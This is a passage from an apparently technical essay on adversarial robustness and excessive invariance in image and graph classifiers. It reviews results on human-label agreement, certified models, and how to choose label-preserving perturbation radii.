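The comparison covers an undefended ResNet-18 and five defended models. Two were adversarially trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step search that Mądry and colleagues use, one within an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 and the other within an L2 ball of radius 2. L0-Sparse, by Bafna and colleagues (2018), uses a sparse Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels. ABS, by Schott and colleagues (2019), learns what each digit looks like and picks the digit that best explains the image. Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white. All six models match the human labels on 99% of unaltered digits.

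In the table, "agree" is agreement with people on the label-changed images, and "robust" is ordinary robust accuracy, which uses the original labels. The L0 attacks used to measure robust accuracy could change up to 25 pixels.

| Model | L0: agree | L0: robust | L-inf 0.3: agree | L-inf 0.3: robust | L-inf 0.4: agree | L-inf 0.4: robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% | 0% |
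| L0-Sparse | 38% | 45% | 19%* | 8% | 27%* | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 63% | 0% | 77% | 8% | 60% |
| ABS | 58% | 43% | 14% | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| L-infinity PGD | 56%* | 0% | 0% | 92% | 16%* | 7% |
| L2 PGD | 27%* | 40% | 5%* | 1% | 19%* | 0% |

An asterisk marks scores on images that go beyond the changes the defence was built for. L0-Sparse, for example, wasn't designed for images in which every pixel may change by up to 0.4. A starred score still measures agreement with people, but it can't be used to refute a robustness claim. The L-infinity PGD model's 0% at radius 0.3 is evidence against its robustness claim, because those images lie inside the ball it was trained on.

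Every defended model agrees with people less often than the undefended model does on all three sets of images. Binary-ABS at radius 0.4 is the clearest case, with 60% robust accuracy, but it agrees with people only 8% of the time.

The L-infinity PGD model has no robustness to L0 attacks, yet it agrees with people on only 56% of the L0 images, 24 percentage points less than the undefended network. A model can therefore become more invariant to a kind of change without becoming more robust to it, so low robust accuracy doesn't rule out excessive invariance.

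Tramèr and colleagues' claim that the models most robust to L0 attacks have the lowest agreement with human labels is only roughly true. Binary-ABS is the most robust model but agrees with people more often than L0-Sparse or L2 PGD. ABS is slightly more robust than L2 PGD and has twice its agreement. The gap between defended and undefended models is much clearer than any order among the defended ones.

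A defended model can have a low agreement score and still fail on fewer digits overall. At radius 0.4, attacks break the undefended model on every test digit and Binary-ABS on 40% of them. The label-changing images cause errors on about 18% of digits for the undefended model and 34% for Binary-ABS. Under the exact-in-the-ball risk, which counts both kinds of error, the undefended model fails near every digit, while Binary-ABS fails near 40% to 74% of them, based on the errors these searches found.

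### How much 55, 21 and 37 images can show

The scores rest on few images. With 100 altered digits per set, the published success rates leave about 55 label-changed L0 images, 21 at L-infinity 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. The percentages convert back into whole numbers of images, and standard 95% intervals (by Wilson's method) give a sense of the sampling error:

| Images | Model | New label given | 95% interval |
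| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Undefended | 44 of 55 | 68% to 88% |
| L0 | L0-Sparse | 21 of 55 | 27% to 51% |
| L0 | Binary-ABS | 26 of 55 | 35% to 60% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | Undefended | 7 of 21 | 17% to 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | Binary-ABS | 0 of 21 | 0% to 15% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | Undefended | 19 of 37 | 36% to 67% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | Binary-ABS | 3 of 37 | 3% to 21% |

All models classified the same images, so comparisons between them are more reliable than overlapping intervals would suggest. Even if the errors of Binary-ABS and the undefended model overlap in the least favourable way, chance would produce a gap this large between them less than 1% of the time on the L0 images, about 1.6% at 0.3 and less than 0.1% at 0.4.

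Small differences between the models' scores are not meaningful. ABS and L-infinity PGD are one image apart on the L0 set. At 0.4, the 18% for ABS and the 19% for L2 PGD are probably both 7 of 37 (18.9%), truncated in one case and rounded in the other.

The counts also confirm that the scored sets follow the looser most-common-label rule, since a score of 80% is impossible with 48 images, as is 33% with 14. If the 2019 counts are right, 7 of the 21 images at radius 0.3 had less than 70% agreement, so a third of the reference labels there are uncertain. The intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

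A more serious problem is the choice of undefended model. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues reported 54% agreement for their baseline on the L0 images and 0% at L-infinity 0.3. Against that baseline, ABS was slightly better on L0, and no defended model was worse at 0.3. The 2020 paper reports 80% and 33% without explaining the change. Whether every defended model does worse than an undefended one therefore depends on which undefended network is used. The defended models also differ from the ResNet-18 in design, so the table can't separate the effect of robustness training from that of using another kind of classifier.

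Labeling more images would be cheap. A confidence interval of about 5 percentage points either way requires about 385 label-changed images. If 37% of altered digits change their label, about 1,040 altered digits are needed. Ten votes on each would cost about $250 at the rates Reznik and colleagues paid.

### The same network at growing radii

The fairest evidence about training comes from a series of networks that differ only in the training radius. Tramèr and colleagues trained the MNIST architecture of Mądry and colleagues with L-infinity radii from 0, which is ordinary training, up to 0.4. Each network trained for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) against a 40-step attack, with a weaker attack in the first epoch. Ordinary robust accuracy rose as intended:

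| Training radius | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Agreement with people on the label-changed images fell as the training radius grew. A second series used the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, as a stand-in for L0. Training at L1 radii of 5, 10 and 15 raised robust accuracy against 25-pixel attacks to 41%, 59% and 65%, but again lowered agreement with people on the L0 images.

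Surprisingly, Tramèr and colleagues report that even networks robust only to changes below 0.1 do worse than undefended networks on images altered enough to change their label. A network trained at 0.2 has almost no robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it makes more invariance errors than an undefended network on images altered by 0.3 or more.

Training with a cautious radius therefore limits the problem but doesn't remove it. This result doesn't refute a robustness claim made at 0.1, because the images on which those networks fail lie far outside the ball of that radius.

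The general decline is more convincing than the claim about the smallest radii. With 37 images, a single image moves the score by 2.7 points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Testing whether training at 0.05 does any harm would require the larger image set and several networks per radius.

### The certified model

The certified model by Zhang and colleagues keeps the original label throughout an L-infinity ball of radius 0.4 for at least 87% of MNIST test digits. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 automatically altered images at that radius, including those that kept their label in people's eyes. The model gave the original test label for 96 of them. It agreed with people on 63%. (The introduction of the 2020 paper says 60%, but the account of the experiment says 63%.)

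The 63% is far higher than the scores in the first table because it includes images that people still gave the original label. People gave a new label to 37 of the 100 images, so a program that always repeated the original label would also have agreed with them on 63. The certified model departed from the original label only four times, so it gave the new label on at most 4 of the 37 images. Scored only on images with new labels, as the other models were, it gets at most 11%.

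The model agreed with the human labels on 12% of the 50 hand-made images. That is no better than chance, as Tramèr and colleagues say, but the model isn't guessing. People gave 44 of the images a new label, so always repeating the original label would match them on the other six, or exactly 12%.

The proof is still valid, because it guarantees only that the model's answer is constant, not that it is correct. For a certified digit, no current or future attack can change the model's answer inside the ball. The proof doesn't settle whether the model is robust on the remaining 13% of the test digits.

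A certificate can even put a number on the failure. The model's answer is fixed near at least 87% of digits, and hand editing found an image of another class near 88% of them. If the 50 edited digits are typical, the two groups must overlap on at least 75% of all digits:

$$\text{share with a guaranteed error} \;\ge\; 87\% + 88\% - 100\% = 75\%$$

The ball around each of those digits contains an image that the model is certain to misclassify. The model's exact-in-the-ball accuracy is therefore at most about 25%, or 37% if the true rate for hand editing is at the low end of its margin of error. The same calculation works for any certified classifier, and the tester doesn't need to run the model. However, the bound is looser when the search is weaker. For example, the automated search's 37% rate would guarantee errors near only 24% of digits.

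### Repeats on MNIST, and hints from photographs

The study by Rauter and colleagues, which also uses MNIST, is the closest thing to a replication. They trained one network normally and then trained it adversarially at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 88.9%, while agreement with people on label-changing images fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Since the architecture stayed the same, this supports the view that adversarial training causes the drop in agreement.

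However, the images were 100 hand-made ones that Tramèr and colleagues had already published, so the study tests the result on new models but not on new images. Rauter and colleagues also scored the models on all 100, including those that people still gave the original label. A model gets these right by keeping its original prediction, which an adversarially trained network does well. The gap is therefore probably wider than 22 points on the images whose human label changed.

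As of October 2026, no published study seems to have repeated this scoring on a dataset other than MNIST. Two studies of photographs address a similar question, and both include results that suggest the opposite of the MNIST finding.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examined CIFAR-10 pictures altered by up to 8/255. Judged by the original labels, its best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled those 2,629, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of the 727, or about 280 pictures, the model gave the same new label as most of the people, so this very robust model followed changes of the kind that the MNIST models had missed.

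But this sample can't contain any invariance errors, because the researchers picked pictures on which the model had changed its answer from the original label, and an invariance error requires the model to keep that label. Any such errors would be among the 7,371 attacked pictures that counted as correct. Nobody labelled those again, and the study assumed that people would give them all the original label. Having people label a random few hundred of them would be an inexpensive first test of excessive invariance on CIFAR-10, although attacks built to change the model's answer are a poor way to find images on which it wrongly stays the same.

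*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* used adversarially trained networks to alter larger photographs from nine animal classes by up to 30 in L2 distance. That is ten times the radius used to train the main network. At that size, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the changes targeted a particular new class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The same procedure with an ordinary network barely affected people's answers.

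The researchers tested a second robust network, with the same design but trained separately, on the altered photographs. The change had to be about twice as large for people to abandon the original class as often as this network did. On these images, the robust network was therefore still more sensitive than people rather than too invariant. As with CIFAR-10, the search looked for changes that robust networks respond to, so it would have missed changes that they ignore. People also could not choose "no valid class" as an answer.

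Neither study contradicts the MNIST result, but they make it unsafe to assume that robust photo classifiers, which are trained with much smaller radii, have the problem to the same degree.

### Over-robustness where the true label is known

Human panels are small and sometimes disagree, so it helps to have a task where how the data was generated determines the correct answer. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) studies such a task with graph neural networks. These models classify each node in a network, such as a paper in a citation network, using its features and links. Attackers try to change a node's predicted class by adding or removing links, and the size of the change is usually measured by the number of links altered (an L0 measure).

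A person looking at a graph can't easily tell whether a few new links have changed a node's true class. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of being linked if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were in different classes. A typical node therefore had about four links, three of them within its class. Because the researchers knew these probabilities, they could compute the most likely class of any node in any altered graph. They used this Bayes optimal classifier as the oracle.

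Small changes often altered the oracle's answer. In a version where a node's features alone identify its class 68% of the time, adding one link to a node of the other class changed the most likely class of 9.1% of nodes, and adding three changed it for 46.8%. Adding as many links as the node originally had, plus two more, changed it for 99.4%. Researchers commonly test robustness with budgets of this size.

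Gosch and colleagues call a model *over-robust* at a node if an allowed change of links produces an invariance-based example there, with the computed oracle in place of people. They then ask how much of a model's measured robustness is of this kind:

$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f, g)}{R(f)}$$

Here $R(f)$ is the ordinary robustness of the model $f$, meaning the number of link changes it withstands at a node relative to the node's number of links, averaged over nodes. $R(f, g)$ counts only changes that leave the oracle $g$'s answer unchanged. If a model withstands four changes at every node but the true class flips at the third, only the first two preserve the true class, so $R^{\text{over}}$ is 50%.

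All the graph networks were over-robust when links carried useful information. When features alone gave 59% accuracy, 30.3% of a standard graph convolutional network's measured robustness was over-robustness under a weak attack that ignored the model. The figure was still 11.4% under Nettack, which targets the model. A plain network that ignores links sets the upper limit on over-robustness, since changing links cannot affect it. The graph networks were close to that limit under the weak attack.

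When the attack was strong enough, ranking models by ordinary robustness gave the same order as ranking them by only the legitimate part of that robustness. With weak attacks, the two rankings could differ considerably.

On Cora-ML, a real citation network, the median node with a single link kept its predicted class through more than ten link changes. This looks like excessive invariance, but proving it would require an exact oracle, which doesn't exist for this network.

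These experiments avoid unreliable human labels, and they repeat each measurement on ten graphs with 1,000 new nodes each. However, the main comparison includes no networks with robustness training. It shows that ordinary models can be too invariant and that this raises their standard robustness scores. Gosch and colleagues leave open whether defences add to the problem.

One result suggests that they might. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports that an adversarially trained network had 82.0% accuracy on Cora, another citation graph, and 81.7% after a PGD attack with a budget equal to 100% of the links. The worst of four attacks at that budget lowered accuracy only to 80.6%. The paper presents this near-perfect robustness as a sign of overfitting. The nodes to be classified were already in the graph during training, so the network may have learned predictions that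 hardly depend on the links. Without an oracle for the altered graphs, it is impossible to tell how many of the unchanged predictions had become wrong.

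## Why training for robustness can increase invariance

Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers agreed with people less as the training radius increased. They attribute this to how robustness training measures change. It limits the norm of a change, but the norm is a poor guide to whether people will see a different object.

They call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if, from any input, every input with the same true label is closer than every input with a different one:

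$$O(x_1) = O(x),\; O(x_2) \neq O(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{dist}(x, x_1) < \text{dist}(x, x_2)$$

*Distance-oracle misalignment* occurs when an input is at least as close to some input with a different true label as it is to some input with the same label. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues showed this for the L2 norm with a photograph of a tennis ball. A perturbation of size 24.3 was nearly invisible, while one of size 23.2 replaced the ball with a strawberry. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small L2 change.

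Alignment is a strict requirement, though. Ordinary distance doesn't meet it even on the number line used earlier, where inputs below 5 are "low" and the rest are "high". The number 4 is low, but it is 1 away from the high number 5 and 4 away from the low number 0. A simple threshold still classifies every input correctly, so misalignment alone is little evidence of how many errors a trained model will make.

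### When the radius is too small or too large

For an input $x$, the smallest label-changing distance is

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert \Delta \rVert : O(x + \Delta) \notin \{O(x), \bot\}\}$$

At 4 on the number line, this distance is 1. Suppose the model is trained to give the same answer everywhere within 0.5 of 4. It must then answer "low" from 3.5 to 4.5, but it can still answer "high" at 0, which would be a sensitivity error because the true label at 0 is also "low".

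If the radius is 2, the model must label every input from 2 to 6 as "low", which is wrong from 5 upwards. Every model that meets this requirement therefore makes invariance errors on inputs from 5 to 6.

A small radius allows sensitivity errors, though a model may avoid them for other reasons, while a radius that is too large forces invariance errors. A rule that switches at 5 makes neither kind of error, but it doesn't meet the robustness requirement at radius 2. A correct classifier can therefore exist, but its answers conflict with the fixed-radius objective.

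A single radius can also be too large for one input and too small for another. For the input 4, the smallest label-changing distance is 1, while for the input 1 it is 4, so a radius of 2 is too large for the first and smaller than necessary for the second.

### Why nobody can simply supply a better distance

An obvious remedy is to replace the norm with an aligned distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. For handwritten digits, the argument goes like this:

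1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Pick one clear example of each digit, ten images in all.
2. Take any new digit, say a 7, and measure its distance to each of the ten.
3. The example 7 has the same true label and the other nine don't. By the definition of alignment, the example 7 is the closest.
4. The label of the nearest example is therefore always correct, so this nearest-neighbour rule is a perfect classifier.

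Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance. The distance between two inputs is 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is useless for training a classifier, because defining it already requires a perfect one.

The lemma concerns perfect alignment over all inputs. A label-preserving ball requires much less, and any norm gives one if the radius is small enough. A distance that follows human judgement better than L2, but imperfectly, might also reduce the conflict, though the lemma does not give an estimate of how much.

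### How an over-robust model passes ordinary tests

A model that ignores real differences between classes can still do well on test data if the dataset contains no images on which this causes errors. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that MNIST digits are so uniform that even an infinitely large set of them might not include the altered digits that cause these errors.

The model also needs predictive features to label new test digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the data must contain *overly robust features*, which predict the label in the dataset and survive perturbations large enough to change the true label. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. In MNIST, this number is fairly predictive of an 8 and hardly affected by L-infinity changes of 0.4, though it presumably has very little to do with what makes a digit an 8 in general.

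They then built an artificial task with such a feature. Each input has a hidden class $z$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature $x_1$ equals $z/2$, and its sign is the true label. The feature $x_2$ equals $z$ with probability

$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{2}$$

and $-z$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $z/\sqrt{d}$ and variance $k$.

In the real world, $k$ is large. At $k = 100$, $x_2$ matches the true label only 50.5% of the time. People who assemble a dataset leave out unusual inputs, which the task represents by lowering $k$ to $1 + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the match rate rises to 95.5%.

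If an input has $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, lowering both by 0.6 gives $x_1 = -0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.4$. This flips the true label, but if a model classifies by the sign of $x_2$, its prediction stays the same.

The table compares two rules on this dataset, assuming that 1% of its labels are wrong. Robust accuracy uses the dataset's labels for the original inputs. The last column uses the true label of every altered input.

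| Radius | Rule | Robust accuracy | Correct throughout the ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | sign of $x_1$ | 99% | 100% |
| 0.4 | sign of $x_2$ | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.6 | sign of $x_1$ | 0% | 100% |
| 0.6 | sign of $x_2$ | 94.5% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.6, the usual score gives 0% to a rule that is never wrong and 94.5% to a rule that fails somewhere in every ball. Anyone who trains for that score will get the rule based on $x_2$. (The published guarantee for this rule is $1 - \alpha/2$, or 95%, which overlooks the label errors.)

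Tramèr and colleagues also use this task to explain excessive sensitivity. They claim that the most accurate classifier relies partly on the weak features, so tiny changes to all of them can flip its answer. This doesn't follow from the task as they define it, because the label errors are random. The other features add nothing once $x_1$ is known, so the most accurate rule uses $x_1$ alone, and that rule withstands any change below 0.5. Their claim would need a task in which $x_1$ itself is sometimes wrong about the label and the weak features help correct it. The result about invariance doesn't depend on this claim.

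### One flaw behind both errors

In the constructions that Jacobsen and colleagues published in 2019, the constant classifier seems to exchange excessive sensitivity for excessive invariance, but the flawed classifier for the two spheres has both faults.

That classifier ignores 10 of a point's 500 coordinates and measures the length of the vector formed by the other 490. It labels the point "outer" if this length exceeds a threshold of roughly 1.13, which is halfway between the largest such length among inner training points and the smallest among outer ones.

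A typical point on the outer sphere has a length of about 1.29 in the 490 visible coordinates and 0.18 in the ten hidden ones. Shrinking the visible part to just below 1.13 and stretching the hidden part to about 0.64 causes a sensitivity error, because the point is still on the outer sphere but the classifier now classifies it as "inner".

Stretching the hidden part of a typical point on the inner sphere from length 0.14 to 0.84 is enough to cause an invariance error, because it moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer.

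Both attacks work because the classifier ignores the same ten coordinates. A classifier that uses all 500 coordinates, with a threshold halfway between the spheres, makes neither error on points from the spheres, so removing the invariance in this task also removes the sensitivity.

Jacobsen and colleagues make a similar point about linear classifiers, which multiply the input by a matrix. Sensitivity depends on the direction that the matrix stretches most, and invariance on the directions that it shrinks most or maps to zero. These can vary independently. A matrix that turns $(a, b)$ into $(100a, 0)$ is too sensitive to $a$ and too invariant to $b$, while one that leaves $(a, b)$ unchanged has neither fault. They therefore want the debate about accuracy and robustness to cover at least accuracy, sensitivity and invariance.

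### Is the tradeoff fundamental?

A year later, Tramèr and colleagues called the tradeoffs between invariance and sensitivity "fundamental" in their title. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) make the best case against this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, arguing that robustness and accuracy are compatible whenever classes are well separated.

Yang and colleagues call a dataset *r-separated* if any two inputs of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Their classifier gives each input the class of the nearest example in the dataset. If you move a picture of a dog from such a dataset by at most $r$, the original is still within $r$ and every cat in the dataset is at least $r$ away, so the classifier still answers "dog". It is therefore perfectly accurate on the data and perfectly robust up to radius $r$, except for possible ties at a distance of exactly $r$. In four image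 datasets, Yang and colleagues found gaps between classes several times the usual perturbation radius after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

If such classifiers exist, the poor results in practice must come from training. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 93% robust accuracy on its training pictures and 44% on test pictures. Yang and colleagues then added *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this raised one robust model's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also says that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

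Others blame the altered training images. Lee, Lee and Lee (2020) argue in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* that these images often differ in meaning from the originals but keep the original label. When they steered the perturbations towards pixels that all classes share, robustness on CIFAR-10 improved. This fits the view that bad perturbations, rather than robustness itself, cause the conflict.

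I find this persuasive about accuracy, but it doesn't settle the question of invariance.

Yang and colleagues call a classifier robust if it keeps the original label on altered pictures, without checking what those pictures now show. The closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart in L-infinity distance, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest digit in the dataset is guaranteed to be robust in this sense up to a radius of about 0.37. But people give some altered digits a new label at a radius of 0.3, and this classifier would keep the old label on all of them. Wide gaps between the classes in a dataset allow an over-robust model to fit it. Yang and colleagues tested MNIST only at a radius of 0.1, and they note that they measured the available data, not all the data that could occur.

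The tradeoff between sensitivity and invariance is fundamental to fixed-radius training, but not to classifiers in general. If the radius exceeds the distance from some input to the nearest one with a different true label, no model can be both robust at that input and correct throughout the ball around it. A perfect classifier would be neither too sensitive nor too invariant, and a definition of robustness that counts only label-preserving changes, like the one Gosch and colleagues use, avoids the conflict. In practice, Rauter and colleagues report relatively high robustness to both sensitivity-based and invariance-based attacks on MNIST after training on both at the same time.

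### The trouble with small radii

Thin but direct evidence suggests that oversized radii are not the whole explanation, so choosing a sensible radius would not solve the problem. When Tramèr and colleagues compared networks across a series of radii, even those robust only to changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended networks on digits altered to change their true label.

The paper's theory doesn't explain this result. Robustness doesn't force a classifier to make invariance errors when the radius is below the smallest distance that changes an input's true label. In the artificial task, the rule based on $x_1$ has the best robust accuracy at every radius below 0.5.

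Training minimizes a loss, however, and a loss can favour an overly robust feature sooner than robust accuracy does. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this for linear regression. With weights $\theta$, the worst squared error that an L-infinity attack of radius ε can cause is

$$\big(\lvert y - \theta \cdot x \rvert + \varepsilon \sum_i \lvert \theta_i \rvert\big)^2$$

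The sum penalizes large weights. A feature with a larger scale needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so relying on it lowers the penalty. Moayeri and colleagues found that L-infinity training shifts weight to *spurious* features, which correlate with the label but don't determine it, when they have a larger scale than the features that do. Training against L1 and L2 attacks causes this shift regardless of scale, because using more features forces the attacker to spread its perturbation budget across them.

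In the artificial task, $x_2$ has twice the scale of $x_1$. Minimizing this loss with $\alpha = 0.1$, without label errors or weak features, gives the weights below. The last column is the model's score for a class +1 input after someone lowers $x_1$ from 0.5 to −0.1 and leaves $x_2$ at 1. This changes the true label to −1, so a positive score is an invariance error.

| Training radius | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Score after the change |
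| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| 0.2 | 1.53 | 0.24 | +0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | +0.49 |

The model trained with a radius of 0.2 classifies every original input correctly and is robust within that radius, where no true label changes. But its prediction stays the same when the true label changes at a distance of 0.6. Training with a radius that preserves labels can therefore produce invariance errors at larger distances, as in the MNIST series.

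It is uncertain whether this happens in real networks, since they aren't linear and usually train on a different loss. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on pictures with swapped backgrounds. Nine of the ten L2 networks relied more on the background than normally trained networks did, but only five of the ten L-infinity networks did. The MNIST series at issue used L-infinity training.

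Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) describe another possible mechanism in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They trained networks on artificial data in which either of two features was enough to identify the class. One separated the classes by a small gap, and the other placed them in alternating bands 10 units apart. When the small feature was smaller than 0.2, the networks nearly ignored it and used the bands. Above 0.5, they suddenly switched to using only the small feature. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, but a shift of a few tenths in the training points determined which large changes the networks would ignore.

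Something similar happened on CIFAR-10. The perturbations in adversarial training were almost entirely broad, smooth patterns, but the trained network became most tolerant of changes in fine detail. Small training perturbations can therefore keep a network from learning a feature and make it invariant in directions that the perturbations barely touched. This invariance is excessive only if the ignored changes alter the true label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues didn't ask people to label anything, and people often can't see such fine detail, so it is still a conjecture that the same effect makes a network miss a 5.

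### Sensible features, wrong decisions

Engstrom and colleagues found that two images with matching activations in a robust network's last hidden layer usually look alike to people. This seems to conflict with evidence that robust networks can classify a 5 as a 3. Tramèr and colleagues respond that the findings concern different things, because their own tests cover only the network's final classification and only changes inside a norm ball.

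The artificial task shows how both can be true. A network could have a hidden layer that copies $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged and a last layer that uses only $x_2$. Different inputs would always have different hidden activations, so feature matching would detect no invariance in the hidden layer. The network's decision would still ignore $x_1$, which determines the true label.

Moayeri and colleagues cite results showing that normally trained networks had learned the relevant features even while favouring spurious ones, and that light retraining was enough to reduce their reliance on the spurious ones. A robust digit classifier could likewise retain the strokes that distinguish a 5 from a 3 but give them too little weight in its last layer. To test this, one could freeze the hidden layers, train a new last layer on altered digits with human labels, and score it on altered digits held out from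 training. If the new layer predicts the human labels correctly, the hidden layers had kept the information.

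## Choosing a perturbation size that preserves labels

A ball around an image $x$ contains no image of another class only if its radius is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest such image. Nobody can compute this distance for real images, but the distance to any image of another class is an upper limit on it. Searching harder can lower this limit but can't prove that a ball of a given radius contains no image of another class.

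A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Rule out radii that are clearly too large, using pixel arithmetic and the distances between differently labelled examples in the dataset.
2. Draw a random sample of inputs from every class and search around each one for images of another class, at several radii below that limit.
3. Have a panel label the results, with "no valid class" as an option.
4. For each input, record the smallest distance at which the panel agreed on a new label. Separately record the smallest distance at which people could no longer read the image.
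5. Work out what share of inputs has a label change within each radius. Then pick one radius that keeps this share below a tolerance set in advance, or give each input its own radius.

### Checks that need no panel

The quickest check on a perturbation size is the grey-square argument of Mądry and colleagues. No pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so at an L-infinity radius of 0.5 an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same grey square. A classifier gives that square one label, which is wrong for the other nine digits, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

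The grey square shows that it is unfair to expect a classifier to keep the original label at this radius, though it isn't an invariance-based example because people would call it "no valid class". At a smaller radius $\varepsilon$, an attacker can shrink the contrast between black and white from 1 to $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is 0.4 at a radius of 0.3 and 0.2 at 0.4.

The next check uses the dataset. Yang and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The last column gives half the smallest distance between two training images with different labels, which is the radius at which the balls around that pair touch.

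| Dataset | Radius they tested | Closest training pair | Closest test-training pair | Balls touch at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three of 73,257 images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes, had three duplicate pairs and two noisy pictures.

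If the perturbation balls around two images with different labels overlap, some image lies in both, and no classifier can give it both labels. On CIFAR-10 this happens at radii above about 27/255, so no model can be perfectly robust on the training set at 32/255.

### Why a gap in the data doesn't make a ball safe

It is tempting to read the table the other way and call any radius below the last column safe. But the nearest differently labelled example is just one label-changing point, and there may be much closer ones outside the dataset:

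$$\varepsilon^*(x) \;\le\; \min\{\lVert x' - x \rVert : x' \text{ in the dataset},\; O(x') \neq O(x)\}$$

On MNIST, people assign new labels to some digits altered within an L-infinity radius of 0.3. These altered digits have faint grey strokes, which rarely occur in the dataset. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so two digits of different classes are nearly always far apart in L-infinity distance, because at least one pixel is dark in one and bright in the other.

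The same thing happens with the L0 norm. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists the closest MNIST pairs of different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair under L0 is a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 pixels. The search by Tramèr and colleagues changed the labels people gave by altering a median of 25 pixels.

Distances between images in a dataset can show that a radius is too large without the need for a human panel. Goodfellow's list also has a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST model up to an L2 radius of 4.5, which is large enough to turn this 7 into exactly that 9.

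### Searching below the limit

For MNIST-like data, the tester can look for label changes with the automated search and the hand editing used by Tramèr and colleagues. Near the radius the tester hopes to use, most of the effort should go to hand editing, because it produced many more label changes than the automated search at a radius of 0.4.

Photographs need a different search, guided by an adversarially trained network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* reports that moving a photograph towards a real photograph of the target class, within an L2 distance of 30, had no effect on which class people chose. Perturbations guided by such a network did have an effect. Those from a network trained at an L2 radius of 3 changed people's answers most efficiently. A network trained at 1 matched people less well, and one trained at 10 needed larger changes to disrupt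 their answers as often. A tester who tries only one guide network could easily overestimate the safe radius.

The effect extended beyond the original dataset. When the perturbation was steered towards a chosen class, people picked that class 51% of the time for photographs of the same animals from another source and 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet, close to the 60% for the original photographs. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the original class was lost. People with unlimited time could still answer differently, so these rates are not a reliable guide for a tester who wants labels that hold under careful viewing.

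A larger ball contains every smaller ball around the same input, so the share of inputs with a label change can't fall as the radius grows. If people see a new digit at radius 0.3, the tester can skip larger radii for that input and try a smaller one. Larger radii are needed only for inputs where the search failed. Each person should see only one version of a given source image, since someone who has seen a clear 4 at radius 0.4 will find it more easily in the faint version at 0.2.

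### Turning the results into one radius

Suppose a tester edits 100 digits at each radius, and the panel confirms new labels for none of them at 0.1, 3 at 0.2 and 26 at 0.3. If the tolerance is 5%, a cautious tester would choose 0.1, where the true rate of label changes is probably below 3%. The 3 changes at 0.2 are compatible with a true rate of about 8%, so to use that radius the tester would first test more digits there. If the tester finds no label changes, about 60 inputs are enough to support a limit of 5%, and about 300 to support 1%. These limits cover only the label changes that can be found with this search and panel.

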